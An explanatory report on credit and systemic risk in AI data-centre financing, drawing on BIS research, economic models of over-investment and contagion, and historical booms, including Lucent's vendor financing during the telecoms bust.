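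The BIS named no AI case of double pledging, but a well-documented case exists in car loans. In December 2025 US prosecutors charged former executives of Tricolor, a lender to used-car buyers, with fraud that included pledging the same loans to more than one lender. They alleged that Tricolor had about $1.4bn of real collateral when its lenders thought it had $2.2bn. JPMorgan, the largest US bank, lost about $170m. The case shows that double pledging can deceive a sophisticated lender, but not how common the practice is in AI.

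This danger is probably smaller in the largest AI deals. Outsiders can't easily check a used-car lender's many thousands of small loans, but anyone can see whether a data centre in Louisiana exists. Hyperion's bondholders also lent to a company with only one campus and one tenant. The danger is greater among smaller neoclouds that have many subsidiaries and move chips between sites.

### Who has lent the money

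Bond investors have provided the most visible part of the lending. Analysts at the French bank BNP Paribas forecast that hyperscalers will sell about $400bn of bonds in the coming year, several times the 2025 total, according to The Next Web's *BNP says AI borrowing will end the credit bull market*. The OECD's *Corporate debt market outlook in a transforming world* suggests that this pace could last. It puts the capex of nine large technology companies at $4.1tn between 2026 and 2030. If they raised half of that by selling bonds, they would issue an average of about $410bn a year, equal to 15% of what companies worldwide have typically issued annually.

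Investors can also buy bonds backed by the rent from many data centres. BriefGlance's *S&P Warns of AI Debt and Private Credit Risks in 2026 Outlook* put sales of these bonds at more than $30bn in 2025, nearly three times the previous total. The bonds spread the risk that one tenant leaves, but they offer less protection if hyperscalers in general need fewer data centres, because rents would then fall at many of the buildings at once.

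Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds had lent AI firms more than $200bn by January 2026, almost 8% of the funds' total lending. They expected the amount to reach $300bn to $600bn by 2030. The 8% covers only companies that PitchBook classes as AI, big data or cloud technology. The BIS's June figure of about 15% uses a broader definition, so the difference does not show that the share doubled between January and June.

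Most of that wider exposure may have little to do with data centres. *AI disruption in private credit* (2026), a BIS staff bulletin from July, looked at business development companies, US funds that lend mainly to small and medium-sized firms. They had lent about $115bn to software firms, about a fifth of all their lending and more than 80% of their technology lending. Their other technology loans, including any for data centres, therefore came to less than $29bn, or about 5% of their total lending.

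A fund that lends to both software firms and data centres is partly protected whether AI succeeds or fails, because software firms would be hurt more by AI's success than by its failure. That protection would not hold if a general credit crunch hurt all the fund's borrowers at once.

Withdrawals from private credit funds have already caused some strain. In February 2026 Blue Owl, the majority owner of Hyperion, sold $1.4bn of loans from three funds, partly to pay back investors in one fund that had stopped offering regular withdrawals. The loans sold for close to their face value, so the fund's problem was investors wanting cash, not borrowers failing to pay. Such pressure affects only part of the market because, as Aldasoro and colleagues point out, most private credit funds lock up their investors' money for around four to eight years, roughly as long as their loans last.

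24-year bonds suit insurers, which owe pensions and life insurance payments decades from now. Insurers can usually hold a bond through a slump, but a lasting loss would reduce their capital, and they may then have to buy fewer bonds from other borrowers. Insurers also own stakes in private credit funds or lend to them, so one failed project could cause the same insurer losses on both its bonds and its exposure to those funds.

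Banks lend to both the SPVs and the funds, and their claims usually rank ahead of those of other investors. US law lets a business development company borrow at most $2 for every $1 of its shareholders' money. Even at that limit, its assets would have to lose a third of their value before its lenders lost anything. The July bulletin also mentions low debt and secured lending as reasons the damage might not spread far.

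A bank is more exposed if it finances construction and expects bond investors to refinance the loan once the building is ready. If those investors have lost interest in AI by then, the bank has to keep a large loan that it meant to hold for only a couple of years, and it has less room to lend to others. The March note describes such refinancing pressure as a possible way for shocks to spread. The BIS gives no total for what banks or insurers might lose, and calls banks' exposure to private credit funds "growing and opaque".

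### Profitable borrowers and narrow spreads

The best reply to these concerns is that the largest borrowers are among the most profitable companies in the world. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon would still earn a great deal from software, advertising and shopping if AI disappointed. Prices for credit default swaps (CDS), which insure debt against default, seem to support this view. The BIS's June report graphs the change since January 2025 in the average CDS spread of 14 large AI firms, on a scale that ends at 20 basis points, or 0.2 percentage points. The average annual cost of insuring $10m of their debt had therefore risen by no more than $20,000.

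BNP's forecast is also mild, even though its analysts expect AI borrowing to end the long rally in corporate bonds. They predicted that the average spread on bonds from financially sound companies would widen by about seven basis points in dollars and six in euros by the end of 2026. Seven basis points on a $1bn bond adds $700,000 a year in interest, which a hyperscaler would hardly notice.

This is good evidence that investors expect the largest hyperscalers to repay their bonds. It is weaker evidence about other firms, since the BIS's average leaves out contractors and neoclouds and can hide trouble at a single firm. If one company's spread rises by a percentage point and the other 13 stay the same, the average rises by only about seven basis points. The BIS staff note from March found that CDS spreads had risen most for hyperscalers with lower credit ratings. Bloomberg reported in early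 December 2025 that insuring Oracle's debt cost about 1.28% a year, the most since 2009.

Fear of default is only one reason a spread may rise. When a company sells far more bonds than usual, it may have to offer a higher rate to find enough buyers, and the March note gives this as one reason for the increase. Banks that have lent to a data centre may also buy insurance against its tenant's default, which pushes up the CDS spread even if their opinion of the tenant has not changed. Oracle's spread was probably rising for all these reasons.

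Narrow spreads can reflect eager investors as well as safe borrowers. The OECD found that corporate spreads now mostly cover the losses investors expect from defaults, which leaves little extra reward for the risk of larger losses. Private lenders also seem relaxed about lending to AI firms. They charged them an average of 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate, against 6.1 for other borrowers, although the average AI loan was nearly twice as large. CoreWeave paid about 9.6 points above the benchmark on its 2023 loan and only four on the 2025 loan for OpenAI's computing power. The rates alone don't show whether lenders have learned that chip loans are safer than they thought or competition has made them careless.

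Lenders charge AI firms about the same as ordinary borrowers. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that lenders should consider these firms safer if they are worth as much as their share prices imply, and suggest that either lenders underestimate the risks or shareholders expect too much. Part of the mismatch may arise because the high share prices belong mainly to very large listed companies, while the average private AI loan, at $169m, probably goes to a much smaller firm. A company can also have both valuable shares and risky debt, because shareholders' gains are unlimited if AI succeeds, while a lender earns only interest.

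Spreads are even less informative about whether losses would arrive together, which matters most for systemic risk. If lenders lose about 60% of what a defaulting company owes, a common assumption, an extra 20 basis points a year would cover one additional default a year among 300 equally large borrowers. It would also cover 19 years with no additional defaults followed by 20 in a single year. The lenders' average loss is the same in both cases, but the financial system can absorb one default a year far more easily than 20 at once.

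A hyperscaler's CDS spread also leaves out the risk in its leases, because a CDS pays out when the company fails to pay its debts, not when it uses a right to leave a building. A hyperscaler that gave up a data centre with no guarantee would save years of rent, so its own creditors might be safer and its CDS spread might fall. The investors who had lent to the building's owner would bear the loss. Their bonds and loans seldom trade, so the recorded value may not fall until the tenant gives notice.

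## Evidence from economic models: over-investment and contagion

Bond and CDS prices show what lenders expect, but not why companies might build more than they need or how one company's failure could bring down another. Economists study these questions with models, in which they assume what companies want and know, then work out how the companies would behave.

The BIS used a model for one graph in its June report. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) explained the model two weeks later in *The AI investment race*, a BIS working paper that carries only his own views. In the model, companies race for a few dominant positions and together spend more than the technology justifies. They finance part of this spending with debt and circular stakes, so disappointing revenue can turn the boom into a bust.

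In its report, the BIS treated circular deals as a source of secrecy that would make a bust more damaging. Rungcharoenkitkul went further, concluding that a bust also becomes more likely when companies use debt and circular deals to commit money early.

### Why sensible companies can overspend

The idea comes from contest theory, the study of competitions in which everyone spends resources to compete but only some win. The example below is a standard textbook contest, not the model in the working paper.

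Several companies compete for one prize worth V, and the losers get nothing back. Each company's chance of winning is its share of total spending, so a company that spends x while its rivals together spend y wins with probability x/(x + y). An extra dollar of spending adds Vy/(x + y)² to its expected winnings, so the company keeps spending more until that figure falls to one dollar. If all n companies are alike, each ends up spending V(n − 1)/n².

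With five companies and a prize of $1,000bn, each spends $160bn. A one-in-five chance of the prize is worth $200bn on average, so each company expects to gain $40bn. Together they spend $800bn to win $1,000bn.

They would all do better by spending less. If they agreed to spend $16bn each, every company would still have a one-in-five chance of winning, and its expected gain would be $184bn. But a company that broke the agreement and spent $100bn would have a 61% chance and an expected gain of about $510bn, so the agreement would not last. At $160bn each, no company has a reason to change its spending. A company that cut its spending to $100bn would save $60bn, but its expected gain would fall from $40bn to about $35bn.

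More rivals make the waste worse. Two companies would spend $500bn between them, and ten would spend $900bn.

If the prize turns out to be worth only $500bn after the companies have spent their money, a one-in-five chance is worth $100bn, and each company loses $60bn on average.

These averages combine very unequal results. If the prize is $1,000bn, the winner gains $840bn and the other four lose $160bn each. AI could therefore earn as much as its investors hoped and still ruin most of the companies that built it. A hyperscaler that lost could fall back on its other businesses, but a lab or a neocloud has none.

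### Why committing early is dangerous

A company that waits to build can first learn how much customers will pay for AI, but a rival may take its place in the meantime.

Suppose the prize in the textbook contest is equally likely to be $1,000bn or $500bn. If all five companies wait until they know the size of the prize, each spends $160bn if it is large or $80bn if it is small. If they commit early, they plan for the average prize of $750bn and spend $120bn each.

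| Average gain per company, $bn | Prize is $1,000bn | Prize is $500bn | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wait | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| All commit early | 80 | −20 | 30 |

Early commitment leaves the average gain unchanged, but it makes it possible for the industry as a whole to lose money. Debt makes such a loss more dangerous. If the five companies had borrowed $110bn each, they would owe $550bn and have only the $500bn prize to repay it with.

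Rungcharoenkitkul also concluded that the rush for a head start raises the likelihood of a bust. Circular deals help companies join the rush. A supplier's investment gives a lab cash before it has many customers, and the lab's purchase commitment gives the supplier a reason to build before those customers exist.

Owning a stake in a competitor can also weaken the rivalry. Google owns part of Anthropic, so when it takes a customer from Anthropic, its Anthropic shares lose a little value. But with a stake below 15%, Google still has far more to gain from winning customers than from holding back.

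### How much of the spending is excessive

Rungcharoenkitkul estimated that AI investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level under a baseline he considers conservative, and about three times that level if demand is less elastic. The BIS expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend more than $1tn in 2025 and 2026. If the lower estimate applied to that spending, about a third of it, or more than $330bn, would be excessive. If the higher estimate applied, about two thirds would be.

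Elasticity measures how strongly customers respond to price. If the price of computing power halves and customers use three times as much, the industry's revenue rises by 50%. If they use only 20% more, revenue falls by 40%. In the second case, a company that builds another data centre mostly takes business from its rivals and lowers the price for everyone. The gap between what is profitable for one company and what is profitable for the industry is therefore much wider than in the first case.

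The simple contest cannot produce a ratio like 1.5, because its prize is fixed and almost all the spending is waste. Real data centres create something to sell. Another standard exercise, also not the paper's model, accounts for this by setting the industry's revenue in billions of dollars at 40 times the square root of its total spending. Quadrupling spending therefore only doubles revenue. Five companies divide the revenue in proportion to their spending.

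| $bn | One company owns everything | Five rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 400 | 1,296 |
| Revenue if AI delivers | 800 | 1,440 |
| Gain | 400 | 144 |
| Revenue if productivity halves | 400 | 720 |
| Gain or loss | 0 | −576 |

The rivals spend 3.2 times as much as a single owner would, because each counts revenue taken from the others as a gain. (This result is close to Rungcharoenkitkul's higher estimate only by coincidence.) When productivity halves, the rivals lose $576bn, while the single owner breaks even. Rungcharoenkitkul likewise found that larger booms end in deeper busts.

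A single owner would keep computing power scarce and expensive, so the amount it would invest is not the right standard for society. Rungcharoenkitkul compared actual investment with the socially efficient level, which nobody can observe, so he had to calculate it from assumptions about demand. The range from 1.5 to three shows how much those assumptions matter. He calibrated the model by choosing its numbers to fit company accounts and disclosed deals. The BIS adds that evidence from earlier technology booms also guided the calibration, so the model's resemblance to those booms is not fully independent evidence that AI will follow them.

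PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* quotes Rungcharoenkitkul's view that potential demand for AI is "clearly vast" and could justify a large expansion. But he argues that companies racing for the same customers will still build too much.

Strong demand may even encourage over-investment. *Toward a new AI winter* (2026) uses a different kind of model, in which a new technology spreads through a network. When demand recovers quickly, companies race to meet it, partly because a growing market can make opportunities seem limitless, and the race ends in a bust. This is a useful reply to AI companies that point to their full order books, but the model describes technology adoption in general, so it does not show what level of orders would be excessive.

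### What happens in the graph when AI disappoints

The BIS graph plots what the BIS calls net economic surplus (revenue minus capex and debt service) against the AI capex committed for 2025 to 2030, from $2tn to $4.5tn. One line assumes that AI delivers its full revenue, and the other assumes that it disappoints. According to the BIS, the surplus shrinks as competition drives capex higher, and it could turn negative in bad scenarios. The BIS gives no values for either line, so the graph is better evidence that the surplus shrinks than of how large any loss could be.

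The surplus in the graph is closer to the sector's profit than to the benefit for society. Interest is a cost to AI companies but income for their lenders. If overbuilding made computing power cheap, the graph would leave out the gain to customers.

In the bad case, productivity falls by 50%, some partnerships between hyperscalers and labs dissolve, and debt leads to fire sales, in which companies have to sell quickly at whatever price they can get. Because the BIS combined all three, the graph doesn't show how much of the damage comes from circular financing, which is the question most relevant to its warning. A third line, with the same fall in productivity but no circular stakes, would have shown this.

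Fire sales are particularly harmful when the asset is specialised, and large AI chips are specialised in much the way planes are. A struggling airline can sell its office building to almost anyone, but only other airlines want its planes, and they are probably struggling too.

Suppose a company paid $10bn for chips, and AI then proves less profitable than expected, so the chips would earn only $6bn if it kept them running. If the company has no debt, it keeps them and loses $4bn. But if it has a loan falling due, it has to sell, and it loses $7bn if the only interested buyers are short of cash and offer $3bn. Rungcharoenkitkul found that such losses grow with debt.

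The extra $3bn goes to the buyer, who pays $3bn for chips that will earn $6bn. But the seller's lenders may not be repaid, and other lenders may value their own borrowers' chips at the lower price. A rich hyperscaler could limit the damage by buying chips cheaply, but it would have little reason to if it already had too many, which is quite likely in the kind of bust the BIS describes.

### How one failure could cause another

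Rungcharoenkitkul also studied the financial links between AI companies as a network and found that stress in one company could spread to others through chains of exposures. According to the summary of *The AI investment race*, a failure can spread, especially when the network is more concentrated.

An invented chain of a lab, a cloud company and a chip maker shows how this could happen. The cloud company has $30bn of data centres and $5bn of shares in the lab, and it owes lenders $27bn, which leaves a cushion of $8bn. When the lab fails, its shares become worthless. The cloud company also loses its main customer and has to rent out the computing power at lower prices, which cuts the value of the data centres by $6bn.

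| $bn | Cloud company owns the lab's shares | Pension fund owns them, and cloud company holds $5bn in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's cushion before | 8 | 8 |
| Loss on the lab's shares | 5 | 0 |
| Loss on the data centres | 6 | 6 |
| Cloud company's cushion after | −3 | 2 |

The cloud company could survive either loss alone, but the two together bankrupt it and leave its lenders $3bn short. If a pension fund had owned the shares instead, the fund would have lost $5bn and the cloud company would have survived.

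The chip maker then loses $7bn, made up of $3bn in the cloud company's shares and $4bn on parts it bought for the cloud company's orders. It fails too if its cushion is $6bn, but with $60bn it can absorb the loss and the failures stop there. Nvidia is much more like the chip maker with the larger cushion. The weak links are more likely to be neoclouds and other companies that have borrowed heavily and depend on a few customers.

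Concentration makes a single failure more costly. Suppose the cloud company had instead divided its shares and its business equally among five labs. The failure of one would cost it only $2.2bn. If all five failed, as they might in the general collapse that worries the BIS, it would lose the same $11bn as before and go bankrupt.

Rungcharoenkitkul analysed circular links within the AI sector, so his results support the claim that AI companies could spread losses to one another. The BIS's larger claim, that the losses could freeze lending to companies in general, depends on banks, insurers and private credit funds. AI companies could fail one after another without causing a credit freeze if their lenders had enough capital to absorb the losses.

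### A crash without bad news

The BIS warned that financing could dry up suddenly, but it gave little explanation of why investors would all leave at once. MIT economist Caballero (2026) offers an explanation in *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, which describes a boom that is rational while confidence lasts and can collapse even if nothing about the technology has changed.

In his model, AI does work that people used to do, so income moves from workers to the owners of capital. Workers spend everything they earn, while owners save a larger share as they get richer. The extra saving eventually lowers interest rates, and low rates support high share prices because they make future profits worth more today.

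AI also keeps investment profitable for longer. Normally each new machine adds less than the last, because there are only so many workers to use it. AI capital can act as additional workers, so the return stays level until AI reaches some limit, such as a shortage of data or computing power.

These two effects can give the economy two stable outcomes. One has little capital and high interest rates, and the other has a lot of capital, widespread AI and low interest rates. The outcome the economy moves towards can depend on what investors believe. Caballero measures their confidence with Tobin's q, the market value of capital divided by the cost of replacing it. Capital grows at the rate ψ ln q − δ, where ψ is how strongly investment responds to valuations and δ is how fast capital wears out.

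With invented values of 0.5 for ψ and 10% a year for δ, capital stays constant when q is about 1.22. Capital grows by about 10% a year if optimism raises q to 1.5, and shrinks by 10% a year if q falls to 1.

A crash can begin partway through the boom. Investors lose confidence, q drops, companies stop investing and the economy heads back to the outcome with little capital. The large AI economy then never arrives, which justifies the decision to sell, although it would have arrived if investors had stayed confident.

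The danger depends on how productive AI is. If AI is productive enough, the poor outcome disappears and a loss of confidence cannot send the economy back to it. The rich outcome disappears if AI is too unproductive, and then no amount of confidence can justify the share prices. Larger government deficits, higher borrowing costs for AI firms and chips that become obsolete faster can also remove the rich outcome.

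Caballero's model does not include circular stakes, but they could affect the boom through borrowing costs. Nvidia's stakes and guarantees help its customers borrow more cheaply. If Nvidia stopped offering them during a downturn, those customers' borrowing costs would rise as investors were losing confidence. Borrowing through separate companies can already be expensive. Caballero cites research by Van Nieuwerburgh finding that the debt for Meta's Hyperion data centre yielded at least one percentage point more than comparable Meta debt.

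Caballero calls his paper "a possibility argument" and does not claim that current share prices fit his model. The model has no defaults or banks. It helps explain how a sudden crash could happen, but it is not evidence that one is likely.

### What the spending implies about AI

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) works backwards from spending on AI to how productive the technology would have to be to justify it. The paper, written for the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, assumes that the largest technology companies expect at least to break even. Jessica Wachter is a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jonathan Wachter works at the investment firm Point72.

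They use the combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which was $155bn in 2022. They assume that AI equipment lasts about four years, so companies replace a quarter of it each year. If the $155bn only replaced worn-out equipment, the five companies owned about $620bn of equipment before the boom.

Wachter and Wachter expect capex to total $2,452bn from 2024 to 2027. In their model, companies want capital in proportion to its productivity. If productivity rises by a factor of 2.7, they want about $1,670bn of equipment instead of $620bn. They spend about $1,050bn on expansion, $155bn on replacements in the first year and $1,250bn on replacements over the next three years. This roughly matches the expected total, so productivity would have to rise by a factor of 2.7 to make the spending worthwhile.

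Wachter and Wachter estimate that, even without further breakthroughs, AI would add about 5% to US output by 2030, a much larger effect than most studies of individual tasks imply. They contrast their results with an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to raise productivity across the economy by only about 0.7% over ten years.

However, they infer only managers' beliefs about what AI can do. They acknowledge that the spending may reflect a bubble, or a race in which the companies expect market shares that add up to more than the whole market. If productivity rises less than 2.7 times, the investments lose money, and some companies might default.

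To examine the second possibility, they repeated the calculation assuming that each company expected to be the only survivor. The required rise in productivity ranged from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. They conclude that the implied gain is also large for each company. But Oracle's figure is hard to interpret because its capex was only $5bn in 2022. Oracle may expect AI to be extraordinarily productive, or may expect to take business from larger rivals, which is the motive in Rungcharoenkitkul's race.

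About 44% of the $2,452bn in spending is an estimate for 2027, for which none of the five companies had issued formal guidance. Wachter and Wachter based Amazon's estimate partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments to use its chips. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and agreed to invest in OpenAI, so some of the spending that Wachter and Wachter interpret as confidence in AI may depend on customers that Amazon helps to fund.

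### The assumptions behind the disagreement

| | Rungcharoenkitkul | Caballero | Wachter and Wachter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why companies invest | To win one of a few dominant positions | High valuations make investment worthwhile | Higher productivity makes more capital worthwhile |
| Whether they invest too much | Yes, by about 1.5 to three times | Not if confidence lasts | No, by assumption |
| How finance works | Debt and circular stakes expose companies to fire sales | Interest rates and borrowing costs matter, but nobody defaults | Money is always available at a fixed required return |
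| What could end the boom | Disappointing revenue | A loss of confidence | Productivity below what managers expected |

Wachter and Wachter assume that companies can always raise money, so they cannot test the BIS's warning about finance. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, high spending is not proof of high productivity, because companies in a race spend more at any level of productivity.

A rough calculation, which appears in neither paper, illustrates how much over-investment could lower the estimated productivity gain. If only two thirds of the $2,452bn was efficient spending, as Rungcharoenkitkul's lower estimate implies, Wachter and Wachter's formula gives a rise in productivity of 1.9 times instead of 2.7 times. If only one third was efficient, the rise is 1.2 times. These figures are only illustrative because the two papers define productivity and efficiency differently. Still, the same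 investment in data centres could reflect either a technological revolution or a modest improvement combined with intense competition.

The short life of AI equipment matters in all three models. If companies had twice as much equipment as they needed, bought no more, and a quarter of their equipment wore out each year, the excess would be gone in about two and a half years. That is fairly quick, but chip makers would have almost no orders in the meantime.

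Orders could fall sharply even if AI succeeds. In Wachter and Wachter's most cautious scenario, productivity rises 2.7 times, as managers expect, but no further breakthrough follows. Companies then finish expanding and only replace what wears out, so their capex settles at about $441bn a year, around 60% below the estimate for 2027. Wachter and Wachter give this scenario a 25% probability because they treat each possible breakthrough as a coin toss. A supplier could then be in serious trouble if it had borrowed, guaranteed its customers' debts or bought their shares because it expected orders to keep growing.

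## Evidence from earlier investment booms

Recessions followed all four booms that the BIS cites as precedents, in US canals, British railways, electricity and the internet. But the new technology was seldom the only cause of the recession, and the damage to banks ranged from slight to disastrous. The internet boom is also the closest precedent for circular financing. Around 2000, makers of telecoms equipment lent their customers the money to buy it, and one of the largest, Lucent, came close to bankruptcy.

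### What the BIS compares

The BIS plots investment in each boom as a multiple of its level in the low year just before the boom. The lines run for up to ten years and show how fast each boom grew and when it peaked. But the BIS used a different kind of data for each boom.

| Boom | What the BIS plots | Low year |
|---|---|---|
| US canals | Spending on canal construction | 1835 |
| British railways | Investment in Great Britain, adjusted for inflation | 1843 |
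| 1920s | US private investment in fixed assets | 1921 |
| Dotcom | US private investment in IT equipment and software | 1995 |
| AI | Hyperscalers' capex, including forecasts for 2026 | 2023 |

The railway and 1920s lines appear to cover investment in every industry, which hides much of the boom. If railways account for a fifth of a country's investment and then quadruple while everything else stays the same, total investment rises by only 60%. The AI line follows the few companies that are spending the most, so it would look steeper than the railway line even if the two booms were equally large. The graph is fair evidence that investment rose and then fell in the four earlier cases, but it cannot show whether the AI boom is bigger or faster.

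How large a boom appears also depends on the starting year. *Canal Investment, 1815-1860* (Cranmer, 1960) compiles figures for canal spending from state and company reports. Spending rose from $3.5m in 1835 to $14.3m in 1840, then fell to $1.0m in 1843. The peak was about four times the 1835 level, but 1835 was a slump. It was less than twice the $7.8m spent in 1828.

Harvey Segal, an economist who commented on Cranmer's estimates in the same volume, thought canal construction had collapsed even more steeply than they showed. States had fallen behind in paying their contractors, so spending lagged behind construction. By his figures, New York, Pennsylvania and Ohio received $4.0m more canal work in 1840 and 1841 than they paid for, and cleared the arrears over the next three years. The contractors had in effect lent money to their customers, unwillingly.

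### Recessions and bank failures

The BIS says falling investment caused the recessions. This is hard to establish for the railway and 1920s booms, because investment across the whole economy falls in almost any recession, whatever caused it.

US canal spending kept rising for three years after the financial panic of 1837, and the long slump began after a second crisis in 1839. State governments made almost 70% of the canal investment in that cycle, and they had borrowed much of the money by selling bonds, many of them to British investors. In the early 1840s eight states and the territory of Florida defaulted, and many banks failed. Canals were only part of the reason credit broke down. Cotton prices had collapsed, and several of the defaulting states had borrowed mainly to set up banks. Even at its peak, canal spending was only about 1% of US output.

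The BIS also says that all four technologies attracted more capital than commercial returns could justify. Commercial returns are an odd test for canals because, as Cranmer explains, states often built them to open up remote regions, and such a canal could be worthwhile even if it never made a profit.

Shareholders paid for most of Britain's railways, typically with a small deposit followed by instalments that the companies demanded as construction went ahead. By 1847 many shareholders were struggling to pay. That year a poor harvest also forced Britain to buy expensive grain abroad, and grain merchants failed when prices then dropped. Several banks failed too, and the government had to let the Bank of England exceed its legal limit on issuing notes. The instalments resemble today's purchase commitments because both oblige those who made them to keep paying even after they have lost their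 optimism.

The 1920s boom ended far worse than the others, though its ending was perhaps the least connected to a new technology. Some electricity groups had borrowed heavily at several levels, with one indebted company owning shares in another, and Samuel Insull's group collapsed in 1932. About 9,000 US banks failed between 1930 and 1933. But many were small rural banks with bad farm loans, and economists generally blame the depth of the Depression on bank runs, the gold standard and the Federal Reserve's failure to respond.

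The US banking system withstood the dotcom crash. The Nasdaq index, made up mostly of technology shares, lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, and investors in telecoms bonds lost heavily. Yet fewer than 20 insured US banks failed in 2001 and 2002 combined, and the US recession of 2001 lasted only eight months. Most of the losses fell on investors who could absorb them without defaulting on their own debts.

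Lenders did pull back sharply from the telecoms industry. Internet News' *Nortel 2Q Loss Expected to Reach $1.5 Billion* reports the equipment maker's explanation that capital markets had "significantly reduced the flow of funds" to phone companies, which then cut their orders. Companies with weak credit ratings in other industries also paid more to borrow, but there was no general banking crisis like that of 2008. An AI bust could likewise cause a severe credit shortage in the AI industry and a mild recession in the wider economy.

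Policymakers may have less room to help than they did in 2001, when the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75%. When the BIS published its report in June 2026, investors expected US rates to rise because of the war in Iran. The BIS also warned that high public debt had left governments less able to cushion a shock.

### How Lucent financed its own sales

AT&T spun off Lucent in 1996, and within three years Lucent was the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment. *The rise and demise of Lucent Technologies* (Lazonick and March, 2010) traces its later troubles to its pursuit of growth. Many of Lucent's customers were start-ups that needed money to build networks before they had subscribers. Lucent lent them the money or guaranteed their loans, often as a condition of winning the order. According to Treasury & Risk (2002), a magazine for corporate finance staff, the sales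 team ignored warnings that some customers might not be able to pay, because it wanted to maintain the double-digit revenue growth investors liked.

According to Lucent Technologies' *Annual Report 2002* (2002), the company could usually record revenue from such sales when it delivered the equipment, provided that it reasonably expected to collect the customer's debt or sell it to someone else. If a start-up bought $100m of equipment with a Lucent loan, Lucent would therefore usually record $100m of revenue on delivery and the unpaid loan as an asset.

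| Lucent, years to September, $bn | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 28.9 | 21.3 | 12.3 |
| Profit or loss from continuing operations | 1.4 | −14.2 | −11.8 |
| Cash from operations | −0.7 | −3.4 | −0.8 |
| Customer financing commitments at year end | 8.1 | 5.3 | 1.3 |

These figures leave out businesses that Lucent had spun off by 2002. The $8.1bn of commitments in September 2000, which included money that customers had not yet drawn, equalled 28% of the year's revenue. Outsiders had trouble finding out how much Lucent had promised. The finance magazine CFO noted during the boom that US accounting rules required little disclosure of such lending, and cited the bank Lehman Brothers' estimate of $7.2bn for March 2000. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* put Lucent's commitments for 2000 at only $5.7bn.

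Lucent's accounts contained warning signs. The company reported a profit in 2000, but its operations used $703m in cash. Its customers were taking an average of 114 days to pay, 19 days longer than a year earlier.

Lucent had hoped to pass many of the loans on to banks and other investors. In September 2000 it helped create an off-balance-sheet trust to buy them. But a credit-rating downgrade in February 2001 prevented Lucent from selling the trust any more loans, and other buyers had largely disappeared. By September 2002 the trust held about $350m of loans to five borrowers, all of whom had defaulted. A Lucent subsidiary had insured these loans and bought cover from an outside insurer for losses above $90m. Lucent expected that insurer to pay it $298m, so some of the losses from equipment sales ended up with an insurance company.

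By September 2001 Lucent's customers had drawn $3.0bn in loans and guarantees, and the company had set aside $2.1bn for losses on them. Over 2001 and 2002 it took charges of about $2.6bn for customer financing, about a tenth of its $26bn in losses for those two years. It recovered a little of the customer financing charges in 2003.

The collapse in orders hurt Lucent more than its loans to customers did. Its revenue fell by 57% in two years. In its main business, equipment for fixed-line networks, Lucent attributed the decline mainly to spending cuts by large, established phone companies. The failure of weaker customers mattered less. Lucent would have suffered badly even without the loans, though they left it with less cash to survive the slump.

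Lucent narrowly survived. In October 2002 it cancelled a $1.5bn credit line because it expected to break the lenders' conditions. It also raised cash by selling businesses, including its power systems division for $2.5bn and its optical fibre division for $2.1bn. Lazonick and March describe the company as on the brink of bankruptcy between 2001 and 2003. It merged with its French rival Alcatel in 2006.

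### Lucent and Winstar

In October 1998, Lucent gave its customer Winstar a $2bn credit line to build a broadband network, according to the appeals court opinion *In re Winstar Communications* (Sloviter, 2009). Winstar had to buy at least 65% of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70% after that, or pay a surcharge.

By May 2000 Winstar had also raised almost $1bn from shareholders and $1.6bn from bond investors, and banks had agreed to lend it $1.15bn. Winstar used some of this money to repay the $1.2bn it owed Lucent. This moved the risk to the banks and bondholders, and the arrangement looked like a success for Lucent, which had won a large customer and got its money back. Lucent then opened a second $2bn credit line, of which Winstar could owe up to $1bn at a time.

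The bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had used Winstar as "a mere instrumentality to inflate Lucent's own revenues". By threatening to stop lending, Lucent pushed Winstar to buy equipment long before Winstar needed it, and some that it never needed. Some of the equipment Winstar paid for stayed in Lucent's warehouses. When Lucent's competitor Siemens lent Winstar $200m in late 2000, Lucent demanded the money and received $188m. Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. The courts ordered Lucent to return the $188m because it had exerted so much control over Winstar that the law treated it as an insider.

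Some of Lucent's sales were also allegedly fraudulent. The SEC (2004) accused it of improperly booking $1.148bn of revenue in fiscal 2000, including a $125m sale of software to Winstar. Employees had allegedly promised customers credits and other favours in side agreements that they hid from Lucent's accountants. Lucent had already cut its revenue for the year by $679m, according to the SEC's complaint. The company settled without admitting or denying the charges and paid a $25m penalty. The disputed revenue was about 4% of the year's total, so most of the danger would have remained even with honest accounting.

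### Nortel and Nokia

At the end of 2000, Nortel, a Canadian rival, had promised customers $4.1bn in credit, according to eWeek. This was about 15% of its revenue for the year, which CRN's *Nortel Reports Sharp Revenue Drop; New CEO Eyes Recovery* gives as $28bn. One borrower, NETtel, received $150m in credit in 2000 and filed for bankruptcy that October, and the highest bid for all its assets was $21.4m.

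In one quarter of 2001, Nortel set aside another $767m for unpaid bills and customer loans, Tech Monitor reported. At the end of 2002, it still had $1.12bn of customer loans outstanding and expected to lose about 74% of that amount. Its revenue had dropped to $17.5bn in 2001, so for Nortel too, lost orders were a bigger problem than bad loans.

Euromoney's *Vendor finance* counted equipment makers, rather than banks, among the boom's "biggest and most reckless lenders". This may be one reason the banks fared so well. When a start-up failed, an equipment maker's shareholders took losses that might otherwise have fallen on a bank.

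Lending to customers did not ruin every supplier. At the end of 2001 Nokia had €1.1bn of long-term loans to customers and had committed a further €3.0bn. But it had more cash than debt and made a net profit of €2.2bn that year, so it could afford some defaults.

### How AI deals differ from the telecoms loans

Nvidia is much more like Nokia than Lucent. Its $118bn of guarantees and $32bn of commitments to neoclouds equal about a third of a year's revenue at its latest quarterly pace, slightly more than Lucent's ratio in 2000. But its operations generate a lot of cash, and it made a profit of $65.3bn in that quarter. Paying the full $150bn would take less than nine months' profit at that rate, though profits would be much lower in a slump that made the guarantees fall due.

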